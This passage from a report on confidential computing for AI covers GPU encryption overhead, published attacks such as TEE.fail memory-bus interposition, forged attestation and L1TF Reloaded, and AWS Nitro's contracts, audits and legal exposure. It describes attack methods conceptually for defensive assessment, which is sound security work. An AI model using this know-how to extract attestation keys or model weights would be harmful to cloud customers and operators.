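Blackwell also encrypts the results that GPUs exchange over NVLink when they share a model. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink's speed by 10–18% and made small messages take about four times as long.

The effect on inference depends on the length of the replies. A model has to process the whole prompt before it replies, and this creates heavy traffic between the GPUs. Producing each new token creates much less. With eight GPUs and prompts of about 1,000 tokens, protection reduced output by 14.4% when replies were 256 tokens, but only 1.1% when they were 2,048 tokens. The headline figure of 1–3% therefore applies to a service that writes long answers. A service that reads documents and returns a short label could lose several times that share of its output.

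During training, GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step, and no software patch removes that traffic. Each step of training a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer with protection, at 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. Training with 8-bit numbers speeds up the calculations but not the communication, so encryption takes up a larger share of each step. This raised the overhead to 24%, a figure the paper leaves out of its headline range.

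### Other measurements

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. It ran its own tests on a B300 server with patched software and a 397-billion-parameter model. Across the 14 combinations of prompt length and load that it published, output fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging just under 4%.

| Source | GPU | Software and model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Patched SGLang, long replies | 1–3% of output |
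| NVIDIA | B300 | Patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% of output |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM before changes | 13–27% of output |

Older results for the H100 vary just as widely. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4–8% loss in output, and the loss shrank as they increased the number of requests and the length of the prompts. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that requests took about 21% longer with one model and 27–30% longer with another. It concludes that operators should measure their own models instead of assuming a fixed slowdown, and this applies to newer GPUs too.

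Faster GPUs may make the problem worse. They shorten the calculations but leave the time spent on encrypted communication roughly the same, so communication takes up a larger share of the total. Yin and Wang saw vLLM lose about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, though they had to use a different version of vLLM on each.

### Beyond one server

None of these measurements covers more than eight GPUs in one server. The largest training runs use many thousands of chips, which normally exchange data through network cards that read GPU memory directly. GPU-CC blocks this direct access. Asad and Grunseid explain that the data must instead go through the main processor at both ends, using the same slow encrypted path as other transfers, but they did not measure the effect.

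Yin and Wang ran separate confidential VMs at the same time on different groups of GPUs in one B300 server. Customers who share a server this way also share its NVLink network. The operator's software decides how the network's switches route traffic between those GPUs, and the customers' attestation evidence covers neither that software nor the routes. So a customer cannot confirm remotely that the operator has set up the switches correctly, although encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable.

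NVIDIA says its newest generation addresses the limit on size. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single protected system of 72 GPUs and 36 NVIDIA CPUs, running at close to unencrypted speed. A customer of that system would no longer need a confidential VM from AMD or Intel, so NVIDIA would be responsible for protecting both the CPUs and the GPUs.

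## What attack experiments have shown

Gu and colleagues found leaks in NVIDIA's GPU-CC mode but did not obtain protected weights or prompts. Other researchers have tried to extract protected data. In TEE.fail, a team with physical access to servers recovered the keys that Intel processors use to prove they are protecting a workload. In L1TF Reloaded, a team rented virtual machines from Google and AWS and tried to read the memory of other virtual machines on the same server.

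### Watching the memory bus

Confidential VMs on Intel and AMD processors keep their data encrypted in main memory. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had recorded this encrypted data as it travelled between the processor and a memory module. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier researchers had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. Theirs was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

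The attacker needs control of the host's operating system as well as physical access to the server. A burglar who got into a data centre would have only the physical access, but a cloud operator has both, as does anyone who buys a server. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that one version of the attack equipment fits in a briefcase and that the attacker can remove it after about three minutes.

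### Why equal data looks equal

The researchers did not break the encryption algorithm. They exploited the fact that Intel and AMD use it deterministically, which means that the result depends on only three things:

`ciphertext = E(key, address, plaintext)`

E is the encryption function, and the address is the data's location in memory. As Asad and colleagues explain for AMD, including the address gives the same data different ciphertexts at different locations. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. The table shows this with invented, shortened ciphertexts.

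| Moment | Address | Plaintext | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | 7F3A |
| 2 | A | no | C41E |
| 3 | A | yes | 7F3A |
| 4 | B | yes | 90B2 |

An observer without the key can see that address A held the same value at moments 1 and 3. If the observer knows what the program wrote at moment 1, they also know the value at moment 3. By collecting enough pairs of ciphertexts and known values, the observer can build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts back into data.

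A dictionary reveals little about data that never repeats, but it can expose the secret key of software that signs messages. Such software works through its key piece by piece and, for each piece, fetches one of a limited set of values from memory. An observer who recognises the value learns that piece of the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by watching a single signature. Programmers often write signing software to take the same time whatever the key is, but that protects only against attackers who measure its running time.

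AMD had already addressed a software version of this problem, in which a hypervisor could read a confidential VM's ciphertext and look for repeats. On newer processors, AMD added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing the ciphertext. Asad and colleagues note that a customer can require this feature and confirm in the attestation report that it is on. Ciphertext hiding does not block a device attached to the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on an AMD processor that had the feature.

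Intel's first TEEs kept ciphertext from repeating by mixing in a value that changed with every write, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory. Server TEEs have to cover up to a terabyte, and this method would slow them down considerably. Intel has indicated that it cannot update the encryption in existing processors. Programmers can instead add a counter to each small block of sensitive data so that its ciphertext never repeats. In the layout Goodin describes, the counter is as large as the data it protects, so the method is much more practical for a few keys than for hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

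### One key is enough

The Intel machines in the experiment were fully up to date, and Intel's checking service rated them trustworthy. With a key from one of them, the researchers could sign an attestation report describing any software they liked, on any computer, including one with no TEE.

An attacker can therefore buy a suitable server, extract its key in private, and persuade a customer to send work to a machine the attacker controls, without entering the data centre where the victim's work normally runs. The customer's software would receive a valid report from a genuine Intel processor. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that he had no way to tell whether a server was "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

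For an AI company, the most direct danger is that an attacker obtains the key that decrypts a model's weights. An attacker who holds the encrypted weights and a stolen Intel key could forge a report with the right measurements, and the company's key service would release the decryption key. The researchers found a similar weakness in BuilderNet, a network that uses Intel's TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. A dishonest operator could join with a forged report and obtain the network's configuration secrets. The researchers ran their tests on copies of the real systems.

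In a large commercial cloud, few parties could redirect a customer's work to a fake machine, but the operator is one of them. Without a flaw like this, a dishonest operator would have needed the chip maker's help to forge an attestation report. That separation between operator and chip maker was the main reason to use a TEE.

### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues then turned to GPU-CC. A customer of a protected GPU checks two reports, one from the processor about the confidential VM and one from the GPU about itself. The GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode answered the customer's request. According to Goodin, the report does not identify the VM using the GPU.

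The customer normally relies on the VM's software to link the GPU's report to the VM, since that software sets up the encrypted session with the GPU and requests the report. The processor's report assures the customer that the VM is running the expected software. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, there may be no confidential VM running that software.

The researchers forged the processor's report and presented it with a GPU report from a different computer, and both passed verification. Asking for a fresh report doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can forward the request to the other computer's GPU and return its answer. The researchers tried the attack on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs in TDX. One was a chat interface for a language model, and the other hosted Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use to run code. Each application appeared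 to be running on a protected GPU, but its work had no TEE protection. The researchers noted on their website that they did not need to own a GPU to do this.

The experiment shows that a customer can be fooled about whether GPU-CC is protecting its work. It did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU or read a protected GPU's memory, so it does not show that GPU-CC fails when it is in use. A customer who sent a model to the fake machine would still expose the weights.

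### Whether anyone has fixed the link

NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. This offers little reassurance, because the attack begins by forging TDX's reports. NVIDIA promised further details but does not appear to have announced a fix that ties a GPU's report to a particular confidential VM.

Others have proposed partial solutions. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that runs work on strangers' machines. The VM collects the GPU's report and places it inside the processor's report before the processor signs, so an attacker can no longer simply present two genuine reports from different machines together. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a draft internet standard, defines a combined result for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs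 on Microsoft's Azure. It aims to let a customer confirm that the processor, the VM and the GPUs belong together before releasing any secrets.

Neither approach would stop someone with a stolen Intel key, who could put the borrowed GPU report inside a forged processor report and sign the result. Even with a perfect link, an attacker running a fake VM could copy the weights, because the VM handles them in plaintext before encrypting them for the GPU. GPU-CC on these machines can therefore be no more trustworthy than the processor's attestation.

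### The chip makers' replies

In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the research, Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope and wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory against physical attacks would make servers significantly more expensive to run, and that the company was looking for a better balance.

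The replies match the two companies' earlier statements, but customers often buy a TEE because somebody else holds the machine. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, was surprised that "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point". Goodin counted more than a dozen organisations whose public statements about TEEs and physical access were confusing, misleading or false.

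Chuang and colleagues concluded that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud". A TEE can still protect an AI company against a hypervisor bug or an administrator who works only through software, but it gives little protection from an operator willing to attach a device to its own servers.

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap, by some of the same researchers, recorded encrypted memory traffic and used it against Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects single programs. Battering RAM used a device costing less than €50 and worked against both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham. The three attacks came within about two months, which suggests that equipment cost was never much of a barrier.

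An attacker could also try to tap the unencrypted NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, says that NVLink is proprietary, so instruments for decoding its traffic may be hard to find. That may be true, but until recently people said much the same about instruments for DDR5.

### Physical attacks and Nitro

None of these teams tested a Nitro server. TEE.fail doesn't let an attacker forge AWS's own attestation documents, because AWS signs those with different keys. An AWS technician who attached a similar device also couldn't control the host's software, since Nitro gives staff no way to log in.

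The memory itself may be no safer. Ordinary Nitro servers with AMD processors, including those with H100 GPUs, use Secure Memory Encryption. Chuang's team did not attack it, but told Goodin that it is also deterministic. AWS's older P4 and G5 servers have no documented memory encryption, so a device on their memory bus would presumably record plaintext, which an attacker could read without a dictionary.

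AWS said in a 2026 slide that the Nitro Security Chip protects against "physical attacks". The chip guards firmware, so it might well stop a technician from installing an altered version by hand. It would not encrypt the memory bus, and AWS has not published a test of Nitro against an interposer.

### An attack by another customer

The operators' promises do cover attacks by one customer on another, so experiments with such attacks are a fairer test of those promises. *Rain* describes one such attack, L1TF Reloaded, which Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues carried out on Google Cloud and AWS.

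Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches, the small, fast memories next to each core. L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), which researchers discovered in 2018, lets a virtual machine on some older Intel processors read whatever is in the nearest cache. Removing the flaw would have been expensive, so cloud operators emptied the cache at certain moments and stopped customers from sharing a core, so that an attacker would find nothing secret to read.

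Hertogh and colleagues combined L1TF with a weakness in KVM, the Linux software on which both companies base their hypervisors. The KVM weakness let them make the hypervisor briefly load data of their choice into the cache. Developers had considered it harmless because attackers could not use it to read data without a flaw like L1TF.

The team rented machines as any customer could and had no inside information about either company's software. Both companies had given permission. The researchers used servers they shared with nobody else, so no real customer's data was at risk. Both companies confirmed that these servers run the same hardware and software as shared ones.

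| | Google Cloud (N1) | AWS (C5) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the hypervisor's own memory | Yes | Yes |
| Discover other virtual machines on the server | Yes | Yes |
| Read data inside another virtual machine | Yes | No |
| Most sensitive result | A web server's private key | The hypervisor's records about other virtual machines |

On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts succeeded, and the successful ones took 14.2 hours on average. The attack recovered about one byte per second and often misread bytes, so the team checked each step and went back when something looked wrong. It also succeeded in all ten attempts made while other virtual machines kept the server's memory, disks and network extremely busy. With the stolen key, an attacker could impersonate the victim's website.

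At this speed, copying a 100-gigabyte model would take about 3,000 years, but an attacker could still copy the key that decrypts it, which is only a few dozen bytes long.

### Why the attack stopped short on AWS

AWS's design documents say that customers' memory is left out of the Nitro hypervisor's address space so that an attacker cannot make the hypervisor load it. L1TF Reloaded is a rare outside test of a specific claim in those documents. The researchers used their attack to inspect the hypervisor's main map of memory and found that it did not include the other virtual machines' memory. The hypervisor also did not keep copies of customers' processor registers where standard KVM keeps them.

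The claim mostly held up. AWS had described Nitro as naturally immune to L1TF, but the team used L1TF to read the Nitro hypervisor's own data with about 95% accuracy. Such data can help an attacker exploit another bug, for example by showing which memory addresses to target.

In *L1TF Reloaded*, their report to the companies, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) found that the hypervisor's records about one victim machine were missing from the main map, but they later reached those records through a different region of memory. They did not establish whether any customer data, such as data in the buffers used for transfers to or from a device, was reachable in a similar way. They urged AWS to publish exactly what it leaves out of the map, because its security depends on those details. AWS confirmed the general method but did not give them a complete list.

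Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during months of development and testing, even though Google had been running a system to detect some L1TF attacks since 2018. An operator's statement that it has seen no such attacks is therefore poor evidence that none has happened.

### How Google and AWS responded

Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers and paid the team more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given. It fixed the weakness in KVM and added a defence that keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's address space most of the time. A defence based on a similar principle had protected AWS's customers.

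AWS also applied the fix. Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on Nitro was "not at risk" and that customers did not need to do anything. The experiment supports him within the limits of what it tested. CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* (2025) reports that AWS called the research "impressive" and had paid for part of it. The researchers praised both companies for allowing the work and argued that cloud operators that keep outside researchers away put their users at greater risk.

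L1TF poses little threat to the servers that run large models today. It affects only older Intel processors, and AWS's H100 and Trainium2 servers have newer ones. A customer who rents a whole accelerator server also doesn't share it with other customers. The risk is greater for the smaller machines that support the model, such as a server that handles prompts or stores keys. Four of the ten Intel-based general-purpose instance types on AWS could run on affected processors.

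### Results from 2026

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. This is more serious for AMD's claims than TEE.fail, which required physical access, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the host's software. Someone with the seed could presumably forge reports from that processor, including ones that describe its firmware as up to date. Milan dates from 2021, and the result does not show that AMD's newer processors have the same flaw.

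The paper cites about a dozen other attacks on AMD's confidential VMs. In some, a hostile hypervisor sends the VM misleading interrupts. In others, it misconfigures the processor's internal connections or monitors its power use. One attack, CipherSteal, uses repeated ciphertexts to recover the input to a neural network in a TEE.

A hostile host can also learn from timing. In its *T-time attack analysis*, Flashbots, the group behind BuilderNet, describes an attack in which the host measures how long a protected program spends in each part of its code. If the time depends on a secret, the host can infer something about it. The maintainers of the affected software libraries fixed them, and Flashbots said it would audit its own code for similar problems.

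Research on GPUs is at an earlier stage. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes how activity on one GPU can affect timing on another through the main memory they share. Channels like this usually reveal how busy the other GPU is or how much memory its work uses. That could help a rival guess which model is running, but copying the weights would require far more information.

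No published experiment appears to have read weights or prompts from a GPU that GPU-CC was actually protecting, or another customer's data from a Nitro server.

### How much a lack of attacks proves

An operator's claim that no customer can read another's memory covers every possible method, so one successful attack refutes it. L1TF Reloaded refuted the claim for Google's N1 machines as they were in early 2025. Google's later fixes may have made the claim true again, but the experiment cannot show that.

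An attack disproves a security claim only if the claim covers the kind of access the attack used. TEE.fail is a physical attack, so it contradicts any service that told customers they need not trust whoever holds the hardware, but not AMD's statement about SEV-SNP, which excluded physical attacks.

A lack of published attacks is harder to interpret, because it depends on how likely outsiders were to find and publish a flaw if there was one. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If researchers would have published such a flaw 80% of the time, their silence should lower the customer's estimate to about 17%:

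`(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17`

If there were a 50% chance that Nitro had an exploitable flaw, and only a 10% chance that researchers would have published an attack on such a flaw, the absence of a published attack would lower the first estimate to 47%. These numbers are invented, but the chance of publication is probably low for Nitro. Anyone can buy an Intel, AMD or NVIDIA server and take it apart, but AWS does not sell Nitro servers or Trainium chips, so outsiders can attack them only as customers, from inside a virtual machine. The long list of attacks on SEV-SNP partly reflects how many people have been able to study it. An attacker who did find a way into Nitro might also prefer to use it without disclosing it.

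Hertogh's team had a working attack, months of access and a successful result on a rival cloud, but AWS's design stopped them from reading customers' data, for a reason they could partly confirm. Their failure is good evidence that Nitro stops customers from using this kind of attack on one another, and better evidence than if no one had seriously tried. The researchers had only a customer's access, so they did not test what AWS's own staff could do.

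## Contracts, law and physical custody

Against AWS's own staff, and against AWS as a company, customers rely partly on contracts, auditors, courts and the guards at the data centre.

### What AWS promises in its terms

AWS added a clause about Nitro to its Service Terms in May 2023, when NCC Group's review came out. In the announcement, which Global Security Mag carried, AWS said the controls against staff access were "so fundamental" to Nitro that it had written them into the contract.

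In the clause, AWS states that its personnel "do not have access to Your Content" on Nitro instances. It adds that they have no technical means of reading, copying or changing that content, or the content of an encrypted EBS disk attached to the instance. It also states that every use of the administrative API requires authentication and authorization and is logged.

This clause goes further than the claims NCC assessed because it rules out any technical means of reading content on an instance, not only administrative commands. It does not mention accelerators. A customer could argue that data in a GPU attached to an instance is also "on" the instance, which seems a fair reading. But AWS's explicit promise about accelerators is on its website, not in these terms, and under the AWS Customer Agreement, the contract replaces any earlier or simultaneous statements outside it. The website's promise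 may therefore carry little weight in a contract dispute.

The clause also concerns "AWS personnel", while two other promises cover AWS as a company. In the Customer Agreement, AWS agrees not to access or use customers' content except to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. In the Service Terms, it agrees not to use customers' content to compete with their products. Since Amazon also develops AI models, the second promise addresses the fear that a cloud operator might steal a rival's model weights.

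AWS can change the agreement, including its policies, by posting a new version on its website. The new terms take effect at once, and a customer who keeps using the service accepts them.

### What a breach would cost AWS

AWS makes these promises to the customer that holds the account. The agreement gives most outsiders no rights, so a hospital that sends prompts to an AI company's model on AWS could not normally enforce the Nitro clause. It would have to rely on its own contract with the AI company.

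The Nitro clause sets no remedy, so the general terms of the AWS Customer Agreement apply. AWS provides its services "as is" and gives no warranty that content will be secure. It excludes liability for lost profits and for the value of the customer's content. It also caps total damages at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months.

Suppose an AI company paid AWS $20 million in a year for accelerator instances and lost weights that had cost $500 million to develop. The cap would limit its claim to $20 million, or 4% of the development cost. The company might recover much less, because the agreement excludes the losses that matter most.

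A customer in the European Union that contracts with AWS's Luxembourg company is better protected, because the exclusions and the cap do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which should include deliberate theft. For other customers, the cap applies except where the law does not allow a company to limit its liability.

Customers of the main American company must take most disputes to arbitration, but either side can ask a court to stop the misuse of intellectual property. If a company's model weights were stolen, a court order forbidding use of them might be worth more to it than damages.

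These are the public terms. AWS also signs separate agreements, and an AI company that spends billions of dollars on its servers has probably negotiated better terms.

### How a customer would find out

Customers have to discover a breach before they can complain about it, and the contract gives them few ways to discover one. By using EC2, they waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers. They also agree not to reverse engineer AWS's services, except where the law overrides that ban.

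AWS keeps the logs of the Nitro administrative API. Amazon EKS customers can see in their own audit logs what AWS staff do through a cluster's API, but AWS does not describe an equivalent for Nitro servers. Even a complete log might not reveal a modified hypervisor that copied data without an administrative command.

In the data-protection terms for its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS (2025) promises to notify customers "without undue delay" after learning of a security incident. But it defines an incident as a breach affecting personal data, which would often include the theft of prompts but might not include the theft of model weights.

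A customer would therefore most likely learn of a theft from AWS, from a whistleblower, or because a copy of the model turned up elsewhere. The prospect of losing business if the theft became public probably deters AWS more than the damages it could owe under the contract.

### Guards, badges and auditors

AWS has guards, cameras and two-factor checks at its data-centre doors, and also uses biometric checks. It escorts visitors continuously and cancels an employee's access as soon as the business need for it ends. Staff must request access to a particular layer of the data centre for a limited time, and AWS does not let storage media leave the building until it has destroyed or sanitised them.

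These controls should stop most outsiders and make it hard to walk out with a drive. They are weaker against an authorised technician, who might need only a few minutes at a rack to attach a device like the one used in TEE.fail. If somebody noticed the tampering, the access records would help AWS identify the technician.

Customers can take custody of some Nitro hardware through Outposts, which places AWS equipment in the customer's own building. The customer then controls physical access, and AWS's commitments that depend on its own physical security no longer apply. But the customer still cannot open the equipment to inspect it. Under AWS's terms, only people AWS designates may move or repair the equipment, except in emergencies, and no one may reverse engineer it.

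Customers cannot check daily practice inside AWS's buildings, so they rely on recurring audits. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm compares a company's controls with published criteria. A "Type 2" report assesses whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year. Auditors generally test this by sampling; for example, they might pick 25 former employees and check that the company cancelled each one's access on time.

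AWS (2024) stated in a SOC report that its controls were effective enough from October 2023 to September 2024 to give "reasonable assurance" that it met its commitments. The criteria covered security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. "Reasonable assurance" is an auditing term for high confidence that falls short of certainty.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes a similar set of criteria for cloud services, called C5. Auditors can assess either the design of the controls or their operation over time. C5 also covers where a provider processes data, which country's law applies, and how the provider handles requests from investigators. This information is useful to customers worried about government orders.

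Such audits check whether people follow the rules in practice, which NCC's Nitro review did not cover. An auditor could discover that a data centre had stopped reviewing its access logs, or that nobody had approved a software change. But confirming that two engineers approved a hypervisor update does not show what the update does, and these audits do not normally involve reading firmware or searching memory slots for hidden devices.

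The operator also controls much of the audit process. Under the European terms, AWS chooses and pays the firm that audits its security each year, and shares the report only under a confidentiality agreement. A customer with a legal right to its own audit exercises that right by telling AWS to carry out this standard audit. If the customer asks for a different audit and AWS refuses, the customer can end the contract.

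### Two kinds of government order

AWS's claim that its design protects data from "coerced disclosure" depends on what a government orders it to do.

An order might require AWS to hand over the contents of a running Nitro instance. AWS writes in *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* that it can respond only "where we have the technical ability to do so". If its account of Nitro is accurate, the design protects customers against such an order, because staff have no tool for retrieving those contents.

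An order might instead require AWS to change the hypervisor to give itself an ability it lacks. The customer's protection would then depend on whether the law let a government force such a change.

American courts have not settled how far such orders can go. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple objected that the government could not make it weaken its own product. The government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled on the argument. AWS could make a similar objection, but cannot be sure of winning.

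The contract would not help the customer much either. The Nitro clause has no exception for government orders, but the Customer Agreement excuses failures caused by "acts or orders of government". AWS promises to tell the customer about an order unless the law forbids it, and an order to secretly modify a server would presumably come with such a ban.

A customer can limit what AWS is able to surrender. With the External Key Store, which AWS released in 2022, customers hold encryption keys outside AWS and can refuse to let AWS use them. This protects model weights only until an instance decrypts them.

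### What the CLOUD Act requires

Most debate about American orders to cloud companies concerns the CLOUD Act of March 2018. Its central provision, now in the U.S. Code, applies when another part of the law obliges a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control." The provider must then disclose the data whether it is inside or outside the United States.

Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering a dispute over a warrant for an email account that Microsoft controlled. An appeals court had sided with Microsoft in 2016. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* describes how the Act ended the case by clarifying that such warrants reach data abroad. The Justice Department maintains that the Act only restored pre-2016 practice and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data.

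AWS writes that investigators need a warrant to obtain content. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause that a crime has occurred and that the specified account contains evidence of it. Since 2017, the Justice Department has advised prosecutors to ask a business for its data before turning to its cloud provider. An investigator who wanted a suspect's prompts would therefore normally go to the AI company, which can often read them more easily than AWS can.

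The Act does not settle what "control" means for data that a provider holds on its servers but cannot read. AWS maintains that it cannot disclose data it cannot access. A government could reply that AWS owns the server, signs its software and could gain access if it chose.

The CLOUD Act also does not settle whether a provider must break its own protections. AWS says the Act creates no new power to compel decryption. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign governments can request data directly from American companies. Morrison Foerster's *The CLOUD Act One Year Later* explains that these agreements must be "encryption neutral", meaning they neither require decryption nor prevent governments from ordering it under other laws. The Act is therefore a poor basis for demanding a modified hypervisor, but it does not rule out such a demand under another law.

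European critics are more concerned about conflicting duties. Fortuna (2026), in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, sees a clash between the CLOUD Act and the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, whose Article 48 restricts the transfer of personal data in response to foreign court orders. According to LexBlog's *The CLOUD Act and the Warrant Canaries That Sometimes Live There* (2018), a provider can ask a court to cancel or change an order if the person concerned is neither American nor living in the United States and compliance would break foreign law. The court then weighs the interests of both countries. This statutory safeguard applies only to countries that have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.

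AWS reports that since 2020, when it began publishing the figure, it has not disclosed to the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. This is reassuring for a European company, but not for an AI company that keeps its weights in the United States, because the figure doesn't cover content stored there.

### What the European Sovereign Cloud changes

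AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, partly in response to these concerns. It is a separate set of data centres, starting in Germany, with its own accounts, billing and network services. All of its EC2 servers use Nitro.

AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a German parent company with three German subsidiaries. One employs the operating staff, another owns and runs the infrastructure, and the third holds trust certificates. The managing directors and the five members of an advisory board must be EU citizens living in the EU, and at least two of the advisory board members have no affiliation with Amazon. European customers contract with AWS's company in Luxembourg.

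The staff who run the cloud live and work in the EU, and AWS is gradually moving to employ only EU citizens for this work. In the contract, AWS warrants that only these staff operate the services and control the technical systems. It also states that AWS personnel outside the EU have no technical means of accessing customers' content.

AWS promises to redirect government demands for data to the customer, challenge any order that conflicts with EU law, and disclose only the minimum if the challenge fails. These promises would give a European manager good legal grounds for refusing an instruction from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle.

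Amazon still owns the business, and Fortuna argues that "fundamental control remains with a U.S. corporation". InfoQ (2026) reports that sceptics suggest AWS could disguise the purpose of a command from local employees or temporarily send Americans to Europe. The contract would forbid sending Americans unless they joined a European AWS company and were EU residents or citizens. A disguised command is harder to rule out, because staff may not understand everything that a software update does.

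One practitioner quoted by InfoQ asked whether AWS or the American government could disable the cloud remotely, perhaps by withholding licences or updates. AWS says it designed the cloud to run "independently and indefinitely" without a connection to infrastructure outside the EU, which answers part of the question. But the cloud may still receive new software from the parent company, and AWS's contract does not specify who writes or signs the Nitro firmware. Commenters cited by InfoQ say the Nitro hypervisor team is in Berlin, which would help if the team also controlled the signing key.

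### Who must be trusted, and for what

The European cloud changes which people and courts have power over a server, but customers must still trust AWS. Confidential VMs with GPU-CC involve other companies. The table compares a Nitro accelerator instance with these VMs, first in a large cloud and then at a host the customer cannot identify, such as a stranger renting out servers online.

| Matter of trust | Nitro accelerator instance | Confidential VM with GPU-CC in a large cloud | Same hardware at an unknown host |
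|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Amazon for Nitro and Trainium; NVIDIA for its GPUs; the main processor's maker | Intel or AMD for the processor; NVIDIA for the GPU | Intel or AMD; NVIDIA |
| Firmware signing | AWS for Nitro; the accelerator's maker for its firmware | Intel or AMD; NVIDIA; often the cloud operator for part of the VM's start-up software | Intel or AMD; NVIDIA; whoever supplies the VM's start-up software |
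| Attestation keys | AWS | Intel or AMD and NVIDIA to issue them; the operator not to extract them from its servers | The same makers; the host, and anyone else able to extract a key |
| Physical custody | AWS, under published controls and audits | The cloud operator, usually under similar controls and audits | Someone the customer cannot name, audit or sue |
| Updates | AWS, which can replace the hypervisor without changing the customer's attestation | The chip makers to write sound updates; the operator to install them | The chip makers to write them; the host to install them |

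Attestation gives customers in the last two columns some control over updates, because they can refuse to send secrets to a machine that reports outdated firmware. At an unknown host, that control depends on the attestation keys remaining secret, and the host may have extracted them.

### One company or several

Customers have good reasons to prefer a single company. AWS designs the Nitro hardware, writes its software and guards the building, so it can fix a flaw across all of them without waiting for another supplier. Fewer boundaries between companies also leave fewer gaps like the one TEE.fail exploited between Intel's attestation evidence and NVIDIA's. If something goes wrong, the customer has a contract with the company responsible.

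Wilson warns in his slides that claims without assurance are "veneer security", but much of the assurance for Nitro comes from AWS itself. AWS signs the firmware and the evidence about the instance, keeps the logs and chooses its auditors. A single management decision or court order could affect all of these safeguards.

Separate vendors help if an attacker needs both of them, and hurt if either is enough. Suppose that each of two companies has a 2% chance of betraying a customer, independently of the other:

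`both needed: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%`

`either enough: 1 − (0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 4%`

The numbers are invented, but the hundredfold difference shows why the details matter. GPU-CC is meant to put customers in the first position, but TEE.fail showed that an operator with physical access may not need the chip maker's help.

The two companies may not be independent either. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and the largest cloud operators are all American, so one government could pressure both the chipmaker and the cloud operator. Dividing trust between them protects a customer from one company's greed or carelessness better than from a determined American government.

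### Checking where the hardware is

A customer using separate vendors can reduce the risk of an unknown host by checking where the hardware is. An ordinary attestation report does not show its location.

One approach is to keep a list of approved machines. Someone trustworthy visits a data centre, records the identities of its processors and publishes them. The customer then rejects reports from any processor not on the list. This would stop an attacker who used a key extracted from their own server, but not an employee who extracted one from a listed machine. Someone also has to keep checking that the machines have not moved.

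*Proof of Cloud* proposes also using evidence from the cloud operator. The customer obtains one signed statement from the processor about the confidential VM and another from a TPM that the operator recognises as its own. If both describe the same physical machine, the VM is probably in the operator's data centre. An attacker would then need to defeat both kinds of evidence. The customer still has to trust the operator's record of where it keeps its machines.

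Customers can also check a machine's location by timing its replies. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signed reply arrives over fibre within one millisecond, the signer can be at most about 100 kilometres away. The real distance is usually much shorter, because network and computer delays take up part of that time. Timing could expose a server in the wrong country, but it could not distinguish a data centre from a basement across the street. An attacker with an extracted key could also place a copy of it near the customer to pass this test.

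These checks establish at most who has custody of the hardware. They cannot prevent that custodian from attaching a device to the memory bus, but they give the customer a known company to audit, hold to a contract and take to court.
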